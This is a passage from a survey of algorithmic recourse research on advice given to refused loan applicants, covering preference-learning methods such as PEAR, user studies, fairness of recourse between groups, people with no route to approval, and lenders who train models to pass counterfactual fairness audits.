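Zhou's results show that new advice can waste earlier effort if the program ignores the goal it set before. In Fonseca and colleagues' work, refused applicants got new advice every round, but it was still often unreliable. Revising a plan should help when a setback affects one person, such as a lower salary than expected, but it probably helps much less when the threshold rises because everyone is revising.

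### The price of a safety margin

The bank's applicant could have protected herself by making two repayments from the start. That plan costs 11 instead of 8 and takes her to 8 points, so she would still qualify after the threshold rose to 7. If the bank had kept its threshold at 6, the extra cost of 3 would have been unnecessary.

Revising the plan takes her no more effort here. If she follows the plan with cost 8 and the threshold rises, she can make the second repayment then, for the same total cost of 11. But she loses time and is refused a second time. A margin is therefore most useful to someone who needs the loan by a certain date, or whose later steps will be harder if she delays them.

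A larger margin doesn't always make a plan safer. In De Toni and colleagues' test on Adult, the causal method based on similar people succeeded 98% of the time with a small margin at step 50, but only 54% of the time with one ten times as large. The stricter requirement may be harder for the search to satisfy. PROBE, another method built to withstand a single error, did badly in Xuan and colleagues' test for a different reason. On German Credit, it required about three times as much change as FastAR, and so much error accumulated over the longer route that 70% of the simulated attempts ended in refusal.

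## Personal preferences and experiments with people

The expert who wrote the invented bank's list of actions gave "change jobs" a cost of 5. An applicant who looks after a sick parent near her current workplace would put the cost much higher, and the bank's records would not show why. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* gives a similar example, in which a program advises a refused applicant to cut his monthly expenses but has no information about the large medical bills from his recent illness.

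Some methods show people a large set of options, and others ask them to put a number on the difficulty of each change. People struggle with both, because they can compare only a few options at a time and can rarely express their preferences as numbers. A method called PEAR instead has the applicant choose between a few complete plans and infers from those choices how difficult each change is for them.

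### Learning a person's costs from her choices

PEAR describes a person's preferences with a set of weights. The cost of changing feature k is

cost = wₖ × size of the change + sum over related features j of wⱼₖ × current value of j

The first part measures how hard she finds it to change this feature. The second makes the cost depend on her current state, as Naumann and Ntoutsi's discounts do. If education makes a raise easier to get, the weight linking the two is negative.

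The order of the steps therefore affects the total cost. In the paper's example, two features both start at 1 and the plan raises both to 2. The weights are 1 for the first feature, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the link from the first to the second. Raising the first feature always costs 1. Raising the second costs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 if the first is at 1, but 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 if the first is at 2. The plan therefore costs 2.5 if she starts with the second feature and 3.5 if she starts with the first.

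The program doesn't know her weights at the start, so it begins with a probability distribution over them, based on what people in general are likely to prefer. It then repeats four steps:

1. It finds two to four plans that would each get her accepted.
2. She picks the plan she likes best.
3. It raises the probability of weights that would explain her choice and lowers the probability of the others.
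4. It imagines that she has taken the first step of the plan she picked, and asks the next question from there. This teaches it what she would prefer partway through a plan.

After a set number of rounds, the program returns to her real starting point and looks for the lowest-cost plan under the average of the updated weights. It searches with an extended version of FARE, the method that combines a learned policy with tree search.

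PEAR allows for careless answers by assuming that people usually, but not always, pick the plan that costs them least. The probability of picking a plan is proportional to e^(−λ × cost), where a higher λ means more consistent choices.

Suppose the program assigns a 50% probability to changing jobs costing the bank's applicant 5, as the expert wrote, and 50% to it costing her 10. Changing jobs and repaying $5,000 then costs her 8 or 13, and waiting three years costs her 12 in either case. The job plan costs 10.5 on average, so the program would recommend it. But when it shows her both plans, she picks waiting. With λ at 0.5, she would make that choice 12% of the time if changing jobs cost her 5, and 62% of the time if it cost her 10. Her choice therefore raises the probability that changing jobs costs her 10 from 50% to 84%. The expected cost of the job plan rises to 12.2, so the program now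 recommends waiting.

The question was informative because the two plans suit different kinds of people. To find such questions, PEAR looks for the set of plans whose most preferred member has the lowest expected cost. Finding the best set would take too long, so PEAR adds one plan at a time.

Asking about costs also avoids the need for a causal model. A lender can't easily establish how much a degree would raise a person's salary, but the person's choices can show whether a degree would make a raise easier for her to get. However, PEAR assumes that each action changes only one feature, so it can't represent a new job that resets the applicant's years of service. *Personalized Causal Recourse* (Tampieri, De Toni and Giudici, 2026) uses questions to learn the person's causal model. Tests with simulated answers gave promising results, but complex non-linear models remained difficult.

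### PEAR's results with simulated people

PEAR's developers tested it on 300 refused people from each of two datasets, Adult and Give Me Some Credit. They drew each person's weights at random, and a program answered PEAR's questions on that person's behalf. They measured how much more the final plan cost than that person's ideal plan, on a scale where 0 is the ideal plan and 1 is the plan PEAR would give without asking anything.

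With four options per question and perfectly consistent answers, ten questions reduced the figure to about 0.09 on Adult and 0.15 on Give Me Some Credit. With two options and occasional careless answers, it fell only to 0.40 and 0.45. Larger sets of options give the program more information but are harder for a person to compare.

The developers also compared PEAR, after ten questions with careless answers, with methods that use the same average weights for everyone:

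| Method | Adult: people helped | Adult: average cost | Give Me Some Credit: people helped | Give Me Some Credit: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAR | 100% | 147 | 89% | 100 |
| FARE | 90% | 286 | 86% | 162 |
| Naumann and Ntoutsi's genetic search | 78% | 154 | 57% | 101 |

Each average covers only the people the method helped. The genetic search nearly matches PEAR on cost, but it probably helped the easier cases. The gap in coverage was wider among people with very low classifier scores. PEAR helped 99% of them on Adult and 58% on Give Me Some Credit, while the genetic search helped 25% and 13%.

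The developers then deleted the links between the costs of different features from PEAR's model. The average cost rose from 147 to 173 on Adult and from 100 to 107 on Give Me Some Credit, but hardly changed for people with very low scores. Order affects cost only through these links, so most of PEAR's advantage seems to come from learning which changes a person finds hard, and much less from learning the best order to make them in.

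The simulated people's costs followed the same formula that PEAR uses to model them. The tests therefore show that the program can recover such preferences from a few answers, but not that real people's preferences have this form.

### Changes that a person cannot make at all

Assigning a high cost to a change makes a program less likely to recommend it but doesn't rule it out. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* argues that methods like PEAR can begin by suggesting changes that a person can't make, because they never ask which features she can't change. The paper distinguishes hard constraints, features that this person cannot change, from soft constraints, features that she finds harder to change than others. It proposes asking about both before the program recommends anything. The person could sort the features into possible and impossible, rank the possible ones by difficulty,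 or give each one a difficulty score.

People can easily rank features by how hard they are to change, but a ranking doesn't show how much harder one change is than the next, so the program has to choose the size of each gap. If the weights run from 1 to 7, four ranked features could have weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7, or of 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7, which would treat the second change as almost as easy as the first. Both sets of weights fit the person's ranking, but they could lead to different advice.

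The researchers built these constraints into CARMA, Majumdar and Valera's neural-network method. They compared it with an exhaustive search that knew the true causal equations and had to return a plausible end state, one at least as common in the data as the person's present state. On a partly synthetic loan dataset, applicants could in principle change their income, their savings, and the size and length of the loan. The researchers then limited each person to a random selection of these four features:

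| Features the person can change | Exhaustive search: people helped | Learned method: people helped | Learned method: plausible end states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

With fewer features to work with, the exhaustive search returns nothing for many people. The learned method still returns an answer for most of them, but the answer increasingly describes somebody unlikely to exist, and the applicant can't tell that anything is wrong. The average cost of successful recommendations rises only slightly, so a test that reported only cost would miss most of the harm.

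Rankings did less damage. They cut the share of cases in which the learned method's advice included the person's least preferred feature from 85% to between 3% and 4%. The exhaustive search improved less, from 61% to between 39% and 49%, because it still had to find a plausible end state. Some people were still advised to change the feature they had ranked last. That may be acceptable if the change is merely hard, but advice to make an impossible change is useless, so a form that collects only a ranking isn't enough.

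A computer also generated these preferences at random. The size of the losses depends on how many features real applicants can change, which the study didn't measure.

Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with people in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*. Their guided interface, based on PEAR, showed one plan at a time. The user rated the plan from "Terrible" to "Great", marked how achievable each change was, and then accepted the plan or asked for another. The comparison interface was based on GAM Coach, an earlier tool that lets people edit any feature. Twelve participants, recruited through local university students, used both interfaces, each time playing a fictional loan applicant.

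None of the differences in the participants' ratings was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 12 people. Their comments suggest a trade-off. One said that free editing let her express more detailed preferences but "took too much time and confused me", while others found it more exciting. Nobody used free editing much.

### Whether people want to be told what to do

Singh and colleagues tested the most basic claim for action plans, that people would rather be told an action to take than an end state to reach. They built 15 loan scenarios from real lending records and a classifier they had trained. In one, a lender refuses a $12,500 loan to Evan, who earns $30,000 and would have been approved with an income above $42,000.

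Each scenario came with three messages for the customer. The first gave only the end state. The second gave the end state and one specific action, such as paying off a car loan. The third gave the end state and a general kind of action, such as reducing total debt. The researchers took the actions from financial advice websites and padded the first message with background information so that people wouldn't choose by length.

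Seventy people took part through Amazon's crowdworking site, and the researchers kept the 54 whose written answers showed they were paying attention. Each played a loan officer and, for every scenario, ranked the three messages from most to least suitable to send. Of the 810 first choices, 49% were for the specific action, 26% for the general action and 25% for the end state alone. The end state alone came last in 52% of rankings.

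The preference varied with the person and the scenario. In Evan's case, the messages suggested that he change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion, and many participants found this condescending. One wrote, "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done." Singh and colleagues point out that financial advice websites make the same suggestions. People may accept advice they look up themselves but resent it in a refusal letter.

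The study's design limits what we can conclude about recourse from these figures. The participants chose messages for somebody else, and none of them had to follow the advice. Six of the 15 scenarios were approvals, in which the customer had nothing to reverse. These six included three of the four scenarios in which the end state did best, so the preference for actions may be stronger among refusals alone. However, the specific message competed with one full of padding, which people were unlikely to prefer.

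The preference study that Verma and colleagues cite in arguing for FastAR's sequences can't support their argument, because it only compared messages that named one action with messages that named none. People might like an ordered list of actions more or less than a single suggestion.

### Whether people want the nearest change

Most methods in earlier sections look for the smallest change, under some distance measure, that gets a person accepted. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) tested whether people find smaller changes more convincing and are more willing to make them.

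Researchers recruited 362 working people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and asked them to imagine applying for one worth a third of their annual income. The participants submitted 16 facts about themselves, including their education, position, working hours and English test scores. Two weeks later, all of them received a refusal with five recommended profiles drawn from a pool of 4,057 other people. One profile required the fewest changes, one was the closest overall, and three were random. Participants rated each profile on a seven-point scale for whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would make the changes to get the loan.

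Neither the number of changes nor their total size predicted whether people accepted the explanation. Some participants doubted explanations that involved very little change. One wrote "That's it?" about moving from a junior college to a university education. Others found large differences persuasive. A participant whose recommended profile was a company president's gave the explanation the highest rating, commenting "The career is too different."

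Willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. One participant would have changed their working hours "in a heartbeat", while another, faced with 12 changes, wrote that there were "too many items to clear". Tominaga and colleagues suggest that methods should set a firm upper limit on the size of a recommended change. Beyond that limit, people are about equally unwilling to act, so making a large change slightly smaller achieves little.

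The finding about explanations is weaker than it looks, because the researchers hid the real reason for the refusals. Their rule rejected every loan above a quarter of the applicant's income. Each recommended profile belonged to someone who earned a third more, but participants didn't see income, because the researchers wanted them to think about other features. The changes shown would not have been enough to get anyone the loan. One participant saw a single change, from at most two hours of telework a day to between two and four, and reasonably rated it unacceptable as an explanation. Small changes might have been more convincing if the explanations had been true.

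The study measured what people said they would do, and it presented all the changes in a profile at once. It can't show whether the person with 12 changes would have been more willing if the same changes had been presented as a series of steps.

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between recommendations instead of rating them. In a pilot, 20 crowdworkers saw 20 refused loan applications, each with two possible sets of changes. One set was closer to the application by the usual distance measure, which treats all features alike. The other was closer when the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change.

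The participants chose the set with the lower weighted distance in only 36% of cases, and so chose the one with the lower unweighted distance in about 64%, where chance would give 50%. Weighting the distance by the researchers' guesses about difficulty had made the measure worse. One participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government one than asked for a smaller loan, a preference the weights did not reflect. Participants also disagreed with one another. Two found the loan amount easiest to change, but one put credit score second and the other put it last.

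The 64% figure applies only to pairs that the two measures ranked differently, because the researchers showed no others. The usual measure may well do better on pairs that both measures rank the same way.

The written reasons, however, showed that people often picked an option because the alternative required an implausibly large change in some feature, not because they liked the one they chose. Choudhury and colleagues therefore proposed a two-stage model. A person first rejects any option that exceeds her limit for some feature, then picks the remaining option with the smallest distance under her own weights. In a second study, with about 40 people over two days, they estimated each participant's weights from a series of paired choices. The model correctly predicted 84% of choices.

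The limits in this model resemble the hard constraints in the 2026 work, and the personal weights resemble those that PEAR learns. The study therefore gives some evidence from people for both methods' assumptions, and against the fixed costs used in most of the experiments described so far.

### Advice that does not fit the person's circumstances

A person may know something about her own life that makes the recommended changes a bad choice for her. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) studied whether counterfactuals help or hinder people in that position. They compared counterfactuals with reason codes, which lenders already use in credit notices to briefly state the main factors behind a refusal.

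The participants played career counsellors to college students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had between zero and five stars in four skills, and a hidden logistic regression accepted or rejected the application. The counsellor could choose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star. The students were short of money and at risk of eviction, so they needed to succeed as early as possible. The researchers paid a bonus of 5 cents for a plan that worked within two semesters, 1 cent for one that took three, and nothing for one that failed.

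The first explanation was a counterfactual, the nearest set of star ratings that the classifier would accept. The reason codes listed the three most important skills in order. Sometimes the timetable let the student finish the courses recommended by the counterfactual in two semesters. At other times those courses took three semesters, although a different set would have worked in two. Neither the classifier nor the program that wrote the explanations had any information about the timetable.

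Upadhyay and colleagues ran three experiments in this form, each comparing reason codes with one other kind of explanation. Every participant saw both. The second experiment used a bar chart showing how much each skill counted, and the third showed two counterfactuals side by side. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the explanation named on the left and the second is for reason codes. The semester figures are averages for successful plans when the timetable was unfavourable, so 2 is the best possible result and 3 the worst.

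| Explanation compared with reason codes | Participants | Successful reapplications | Semesters needed | Preferred it to reason codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% and 77.2% | 2.90 and 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of importance | 100 | 81.0% and 79.2% | 2.62 and 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% and 72.3% | 2.95 and 2.36 | 75% |

In the first experiment, showing participants one counterfactual led to no more successful reapplications than showing them reason codes, although the counterfactual described a profile that was certain to pass. Most participants followed it closely. The plans that failed must have departed from it, and some participants wrote that they had changed the courses to save time. Successful participants took almost half a semester longer with the counterfactual than with reason codes when the timetable was unfavourable, but were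 slightly faster with it when the timetable was favourable (2.00 semesters against 2.08).

The written comments suggest why. Participants shown a counterfactual mostly focused on meeting its target. Those shown reason codes were more likely to mention time, and when the most important skill wasn't available early enough, they moved on to the next one. The bar chart showed the same skills in more detail, but it led some participants to return to the most important skill even when waiting for that skill's course would delay the student by a semester.

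Offering two counterfactuals raised the success rate by nearly 16 percentage points. When one of them fitted the timetable, people also took less time than with reason codes, at 2.13 semesters against 2.34. When neither fitted, most people followed one anyway, and some wrote that they felt they had no choice. Offering several options therefore helps people if one of the options suits them, as the researchers who developed diverse counterfactuals hoped, but it doesn't help them see a route that isn't on the list.

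Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to speed under the unfavourable timetable because they think this timetable most resembles real life, where a program rarely knows everything that matters to a person. Reason codes did best on that measure in all three experiments, but the measure excludes failed plans, and reason codes produced many more of those in the third experiment. Whether a student would rather risk a second rejection or wait another semester depends on her circumstances, and someone close to eviction might reasonably fear both the rejection and the delay.

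The setting also favoured reason codes. With four skills, people can infer the full order from a ranked list of three, and every extra star helps. A credit model may use dozens of features, some of which help only up to a point, so a list of three or four would not show an applicant how the others matter or how much she needs to change. The experiments still show that a counterfactual can steer people away from a better route, even in a very simple task, but how often this happens to loan applicants is unknown.

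### Ordered plans and real applicants

Multi-step recourse depends on information like the college timetable. With it, a program could have given each student a course plan for each semester, and the student would have finished in two semesters. A program without the timetable might have put the courses in an order that the college didn't offer, and participants would perhaps have tried to follow that plan as closely as they followed the counterfactuals. Upadhyay and colleagues didn't test ordered plans, so their results show why a plan needs to fit a person's circumstances, but not whether a plan helps more than an end state alone.

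None of the experiments described here gave some people an end state and others an ordered plan for reaching the same decision. Singh and colleagues came closest, but they tested single actions. None of the experiments followed people whom a real institution had refused. Tominaga and colleagues' participants were the most similar, since they received advice about their own lives after a two-week wait, but the loan was imaginary. In 2024, *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* described evaluation with real users as still missing from research on recourse. It attributed this to the difficulty of creating a situation in which people feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their lives.

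A lender already refuses people, so it could run an experiment on real refusals. It could choose at random which refused applicants receive an end state, a list of reasons or an ordered plan, and then record who reapplies, when, and with what result. Asking applicants which letter they preferred would be easier but could mislead. In each of Upadhyay and colleagues' three experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the explanation that led to slower success when the timetable was unfavourable. The lender would also need to find out how much time and money people spent on advice that failed, since someone may follow a long plan for years before being refused again.

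## Who gets affordable recourse, and who gets none

Even if a lender approves two groups equally often, refused applicants in one group may need far more time and money to get approved than those in the other. Most research on fairness in automated decisions compares the decisions, such as the shares of men and women who get a loan. Research on fairness of recourse compares what refused people in each group would have to do to get a different decision.

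Suppose five people from the north of a town and five from the south apply to the invented bank, which approves scores of 6 or more:

| Applicants | Scores | Approved | Average shortfall of those refused | Extra income needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9, 7, 5.5, 5, 4.5 | 2 of 5 | 1 point | $5,000 |
| South | 9, 7, 4, 3, 2 | 2 of 5 | 3 points | $15,000 |

The approval rates are equal, but refused southerners need three times as much extra income as refused northerners.

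Even a classifier that never makes a mistake can leave refused people in one group further from approval than those in another. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) describes two groups with the same average income, where incomes in one group vary twice as much as in the other. Only people with above-average incomes qualify for a credit card, and the classifier identifies them perfectly. It approves half of each group and passes several standard tests of fair prediction. But if the standard deviations are $10,000 and $20,000, refused people fall short by about $8,000 on average in one group and $16,000 in the other. Groups can also have equal average shortfalls but very different approval rates.

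### Equalising the average distance

The earliest remedy trains the classifier so that refused people in each group are, on average, equally far from the decision boundary. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty for the difference between the two groups' averages when training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Because the averages depend on whom the classifier refuses, which changes during training, the method first trains an ordinary classifier and records whom it refuses. It then trains a new one with the penalty calculated for those people, and repeats this until the refusals stop changing.

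When a classifier has no formula for a person's distance from the decision boundary, they estimate it by fitting a simple linear model around each person. They then retrain the classifier, giving refused people less weight the further they are from the boundary, which tends to move the boundary towards those people.

A lender could instead leave the classifier unchanged and give more demanding advice to the group with easier recourse. Gupta and colleagues reject this because people in that group could still choose the easier route.

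Tests of the penalty and reweighting methods on four datasets compared married people with others, women with men, or people under 35 with older people. The penalty reduced the difference in average distance between groups by 51% to 100% on the training data, but by only 0% to 55% on new people. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. The reweighting method reduced the difference by 14% to 100% on new people, usually with an accuracy loss of 2% or less, though the loss reached about 7% in some tests. Most of the test sets had 200 people, and the classifier refused only some of them, so these percentages are probably unstable.

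The difference in average shortfall between the two sides of town can shrink without anyone being better off. If the invented bank raised its threshold from 6 to 7.5, it would refuse one more person from each side, and everyone it already refused would need another 1.5 points. The average shortfalls would become 2 and 3.5 points, so the difference would shrink from 2 points to 1.5. The accuracy requirement limits such changes during training, but anyone who reports only the difference could present this as progress.

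### Comparing a person with a counterpart in another group

Two people at the same distance from the boundary may need very different amounts of effort to cross it. The earlier borrower with a $75,000 salary needed a raise of only $10,000 because she saved 30% of her extra pay. Someone with the same record who sends all extra pay to relatives would need a raise of $25,000. If people in one group support relatives more often, comparing the groups' distances from the boundary would not show this difference in effort.

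Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore replace distance with the effort required by the least demanding intervention in a structural causal model. They also call recourse individually fair if it would have required the same effort had the person belonged to another group, with her unobserved circumstances unchanged. The causal model estimates what her features would have been in that case.

Equal group averages can hide unfairness to individuals. In one example, a single yes-or-no feature determines the decision, and half of each group has it. But everyone who has the feature would have lacked it as a member of the other group, and everyone who lacks it would have had it. The average cost of recourse is the same for both groups, although every person's decision depends on group membership.

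A classifier provably gives individually fair recourse if it uses only features that group membership does not influence, provided that the available actions and their costs are the same for both groups. It can also use the unobserved terms of the causal model, which describe the part of each feature that group membership does not explain. The actions or costs differ between groups if, for example, the law bars one group from a job or other people discourage its members from getting a certificate.

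They compared these approaches on simulated data with three features that influence one another. The table shows results for support vector machines when the true rule was linear:

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | Difference in average distance | Difference in average causal cost | Largest individual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features and the group | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
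| The same, with Gupta and colleagues' penalty | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Only features the group does not influence | 67.4% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Those features and the unobserved terms | 89.6% | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0 |

The last classifier is accurate and individually fair, but its difference in average causal cost is larger than the ordinary classifier's. It also relies on the true unobserved terms, which are known in a simulation but which a lender would have to estimate. The penalty greatly reduces accuracy on this data, but when the true rule was non-linear, accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 90.7%.

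A case study on the Adult income data compared eight groups defined by sex, age and nationality. The classifier used none of these features, but the average cost of recourse differed by as much as 33.32 between groups. The largest individual difference, 61.53, was for a woman aged 38 or older from outside the United States who had finished high school and worked 25 hours a week without pay. The program advised her to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. Her estimated counterpart, an American man in the same age group, could qualify by going to professional school, at a cost of 5.5.

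These costs are hard to take literally. The cost of 67 is the number of extra hours worked per week, so a professional degree counts for less than six extra weekly hours. The differences could be much smaller on a more sensible scale, but the advice is still very unequal, since 92 hours a week is about 13 hours a day without a day off.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also propose changing people's circumstances instead of the classifier. In the credit card example, the classifier could make recourse equal only by approving everyone or refusing everyone. A subsidy could bring the groups closer without changing any decision. If everyone in the more varied group who is more than $15,000 below the threshold received $15,000, the average shortfall in that group would fall from about $16,000 to $9,200, compared with $8,000 in the other group. Of the subsidies they compared, the one that narrowed the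 difference most was also the most expensive. The public would presumably pay for a subsidy, whereas the lender bears the cost of changing the classifier.

### Unequal starting points

Some people need several attempts to get approved. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) describes two students who apply to a school's gifted programme. Anne's score is just below the cut-off and Dawn's is far below it, probably because of their families' different circumstances. Both work hard and improve a great deal. Anne gets in on her next attempt, but Dawn applies three more times, improving each time, and never gets in.

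Their work rests on the ideal that people should not lose out because of circumstances they did not choose, and that effort should count. Following the economist John Roemer, they argue for comparing people only with others who started from similar circumstances.

Bell and colleagues extend the simulation of scarce loans by Fonseca and colleagues to two groups, one of which, the disadvantaged group, tends to start with lower scores. They measure effort-to-recourse, the average total effort of people who succeeded after a refusal, and time-to-recourse, the average number of rounds between those people's first refusal and their success. In one run of 20 rounds, the disadvantaged group made noticeably more effort per success throughout. A selection rule that takes starting circumstances into account and rewards effort reduced the differences between the groups.

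Both measures include only people who eventually succeed, so they leave out Dawn. Bell and colleagues report that including the effort of people who never succeeded did not change their findings, but this may not hold outside the simulation. They also prove that the ratio of the groups' effort-to-recourse is proportional to the ratio of their members' expected effort. A group with little spare time could therefore look well treated because its members attempt less, so the time measure matters too.

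*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) defines fairness by opportunity instead of effort. Under its definition, refused people in each group should have the same opportunities to get the favorable outcome.

### Refusals that no permitted action can reverse

Measures of average cost don't handle people with no recourse well. If the southern applicant who is four points short could never reach the required 6, leaving him out would lower his group's average shortfall from 3 points to 2.5, and recourse would look fairer. The distance measure used by Gupta and colleagues would include him, but only because it ignores which features people can change.

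*Prediction without Preclusion* gives an example with 150 past borrowers and two yes-or-no features: whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes but never back. A majority of borrowers repaid in every combination of these features except yes to both, where 15 of 42 repaid. The most accurate model refuses all 42, and none of them can move to another combination.

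To find such cases in real data, the method lists every state a person can reach. A solver finds the smallest permitted change, records the result, excludes that change and solves again until no changes remain. The program then runs the classifier on every state in the list. If the classifier rejects them all, the person has no recourse. Because the list does not depend on the classifier, a lender can reuse it to test many models. The lists can get very long, so the program handles features separately where they can change independently.

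Sometimes the program can skip the queries. If a person's reachable states contain a larger share of the borrowers who repaid than the share the model wrongly refuses, the model must approve at least one of those states. In the example, the 42 people's only reachable state contains 15 of the 90 borrowers who repaid, or 16.7%. The most accurate model wrongly refuses exactly those 15, so the two shares are equal and the guarantee does not apply.

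The researchers tested three types of model on three lending datasets. They included only constraints that nobody could dispute, such as that a person's credit history cannot grow by two years unless she also gets two years older. XGBoost, one of the model types, adds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table shows the share of refused people who had no recourse:

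| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The true shares of people without recourse are probably higher, since many people face constraints of their own. The method can prove that someone has no recourse only when the features have a finite number of possible values, and it assumes that the effect of each action is certain.

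The type of model is a poor guide to how many refused applicants will have no recourse, so a lender has to test the particular model it plans to use. On the FICO data, the XGBoost model in the table was about as accurate as the random forest and left fewer applicants without recourse. But Cheon and colleagues found that 53.1% of the people refused by their own XGBoost model on the same data had no recourse, although their figures for the other two types of model were identical to those in the table.

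Cheon and colleagues also found that, with logistic regression on the FICO data, 41.0% of refused people could get approval by changing a single feature and 36.8% only by changing several. An ordered plan seems most likely to help those who must change several. With a random forest on the Give Me Some Credit data, 93.2% needed to change only one feature.

Common methods often fail to detect when someone has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues' solver can enforce limits on each feature separately, but not all the links between features. With logistic regression on the FICO data, it gave 41.1% of refused people advice that broke a constraint. DiCE did so for 16.6% to 57.7% of refused people, depending on the dataset and model. With only simple constraints, Ustun and colleagues' solver found apparent recourse for about 99% of people on the FICO data, although 22.2% had none. Methods with high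 validity in tests with simple constraints may therefore be giving a lot of impossible advice.

Methods can also miss recourse that exists. On the FICO data, about a fifth of all refused people had recourse but got no answer from DiCE. Similarly, a method such as FACE may find no path for an applicant in a sparse region of the data, even though the applicant has recourse.

Lenders see repayment records only for people they approve, so someone with no route to approval can never show that she would repay, and the lender can never find out if it was wrong to refuse her. *Prediction without Preclusion* connects this with the 26 million Americans who have no credit record and whose creditworthiness lenders therefore cannot assess.

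### Models trained to pass an audit

An auditor could check fairness by running a counterfactual search for refused people in each group and comparing how difficult the suggested changes are on average. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest lender can train a model to pass this test while still giving one group advice that is easier to follow.

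The trick exploits searches that move step by step from a person's record towards lower values of a formula like Wachter and colleagues', because such searches may stop at a local minimum. The lender trains the model so that searches from true records stop at distant accepted states, equally far away for both groups. It also finds a small change to the data that leads the same search to a much closer accepted state. In one example, the lender adds half a year to each man's age before running the search. The auditor, using the true ages, finds recourse about equally hard for men and women, while the lender gives the men easier advice.

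The first stage of training searches for a small change that would get refused people in the favoured group approved, while keeping the model accurate. The second stage keeps that change fixed and adjusts the model until costs look equal on true records and are lower after the change.

Slack and colleagues tested this on German Credit, with women as the protected group, and on data about violent crime in American communities, with majority-black communities as the protected group. The table shows average costs for two of the four search methods:

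| Data and search | Protected group | Other group | Other group after the small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, Wachter and colleagues' search | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| Crime, DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |
| German Credit, Wachter and colleagues' search | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 |
| German Credit, DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 |

Across all four methods, the change reduced the effort of recourse for the favoured group by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1. Accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of an ordinary model's. Summed over all features, the change ranged from 0.09 to 2.50 standard deviations. It was largest on German Credit, where the search used only seven features, and an auditor might notice a change of that size.

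The easier route was always open to the favoured group, but the search did not find it from their true records. An exact solver would be much harder to manipulate because it finds the nearest accepted state, so moving the starting point slightly can shorten the distance by no more than the size of the move. Slack and colleagues call for methods with guarantees of this kind.

They also tested simpler defences on the crime data. Adding random noise to the starting point cut the advantage from 20.1 times to 1.2 times for Wachter and colleagues' search, but the model trained to exploit this search was 75.3% accurate with the noise, compared with 80.9% without it. Searching over fewer features and using a smaller model also weakened the manipulation, although a model with a quarter of the parameters was much less accurate.

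The attack assumes the lender knows which search the auditor will use. This is plausible because regulators often publish their tests. Slack and colleagues left open whether a model trained to fool one search would fool another.

### The cost of a whole sequence

Most of these measures compare an applicant's current state with an end state. A sequence of actions also takes time, requires money at particular moments, and may include steps that some people cannot take. The experiments above do not test how these factors affect fairness between groups, so the argument below is based on how plans work.

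Suppose three people have the same record as the invented bank's applicant, with an income of $40,000, debt of $20,000 and one year in the job. All three are three points short, so they are equally far from approval by any measure of distance. The first gets $10,000 from her parents, pays off half her debt and qualifies within days. The second has no such help, so she changes jobs and then saves for a $5,000 repayment, at a cost of 8 on the expert's list. The third has a visa that ties her to her employer, so she cannot change jobs and has to wait three years, at a cost of 12.

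If wealthy parents are more common in one group and restrictive visas in another, the groups could have identical records but very unequal recourse. A visa holder might even lose their recourse if the bank changed its rule during those three years.

A plan's total cost also doesn't show when people have to pay. A plan that starts with a course fee and ends with a raise may cost as much overall as one that starts with the raise, but someone without savings can begin only the second. Many of the Americans whom the Federal Reserve found unable to cover a $400 emergency could not begin the first, even if its total cost were low.

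Early advantages can also make later steps easier. In Naumann and Ntoutsi's example, having a degree reduced the effort of getting a job, so people who start with a degree would need fewer steps and less effort for those that remain.

An auditor could compare groups on how long their plans take, how much money people need before the first benefit arrives, and what share of each group can take each step. Lists of reachable states could help with the last comparison. For example, the auditor could remove "change jobs" for visa holders and count how many lose every route. This would require asking people about their circumstances, including some that a lender perhaps should not know.

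### Adapting to a target that nobody has justified

Recourse could be equal across groups and still involve a pointless requirement. If years in the job had nothing to do with repayment, the invented bank could make refused people in both groups wait three years and still satisfy every measure of fairness between groups.

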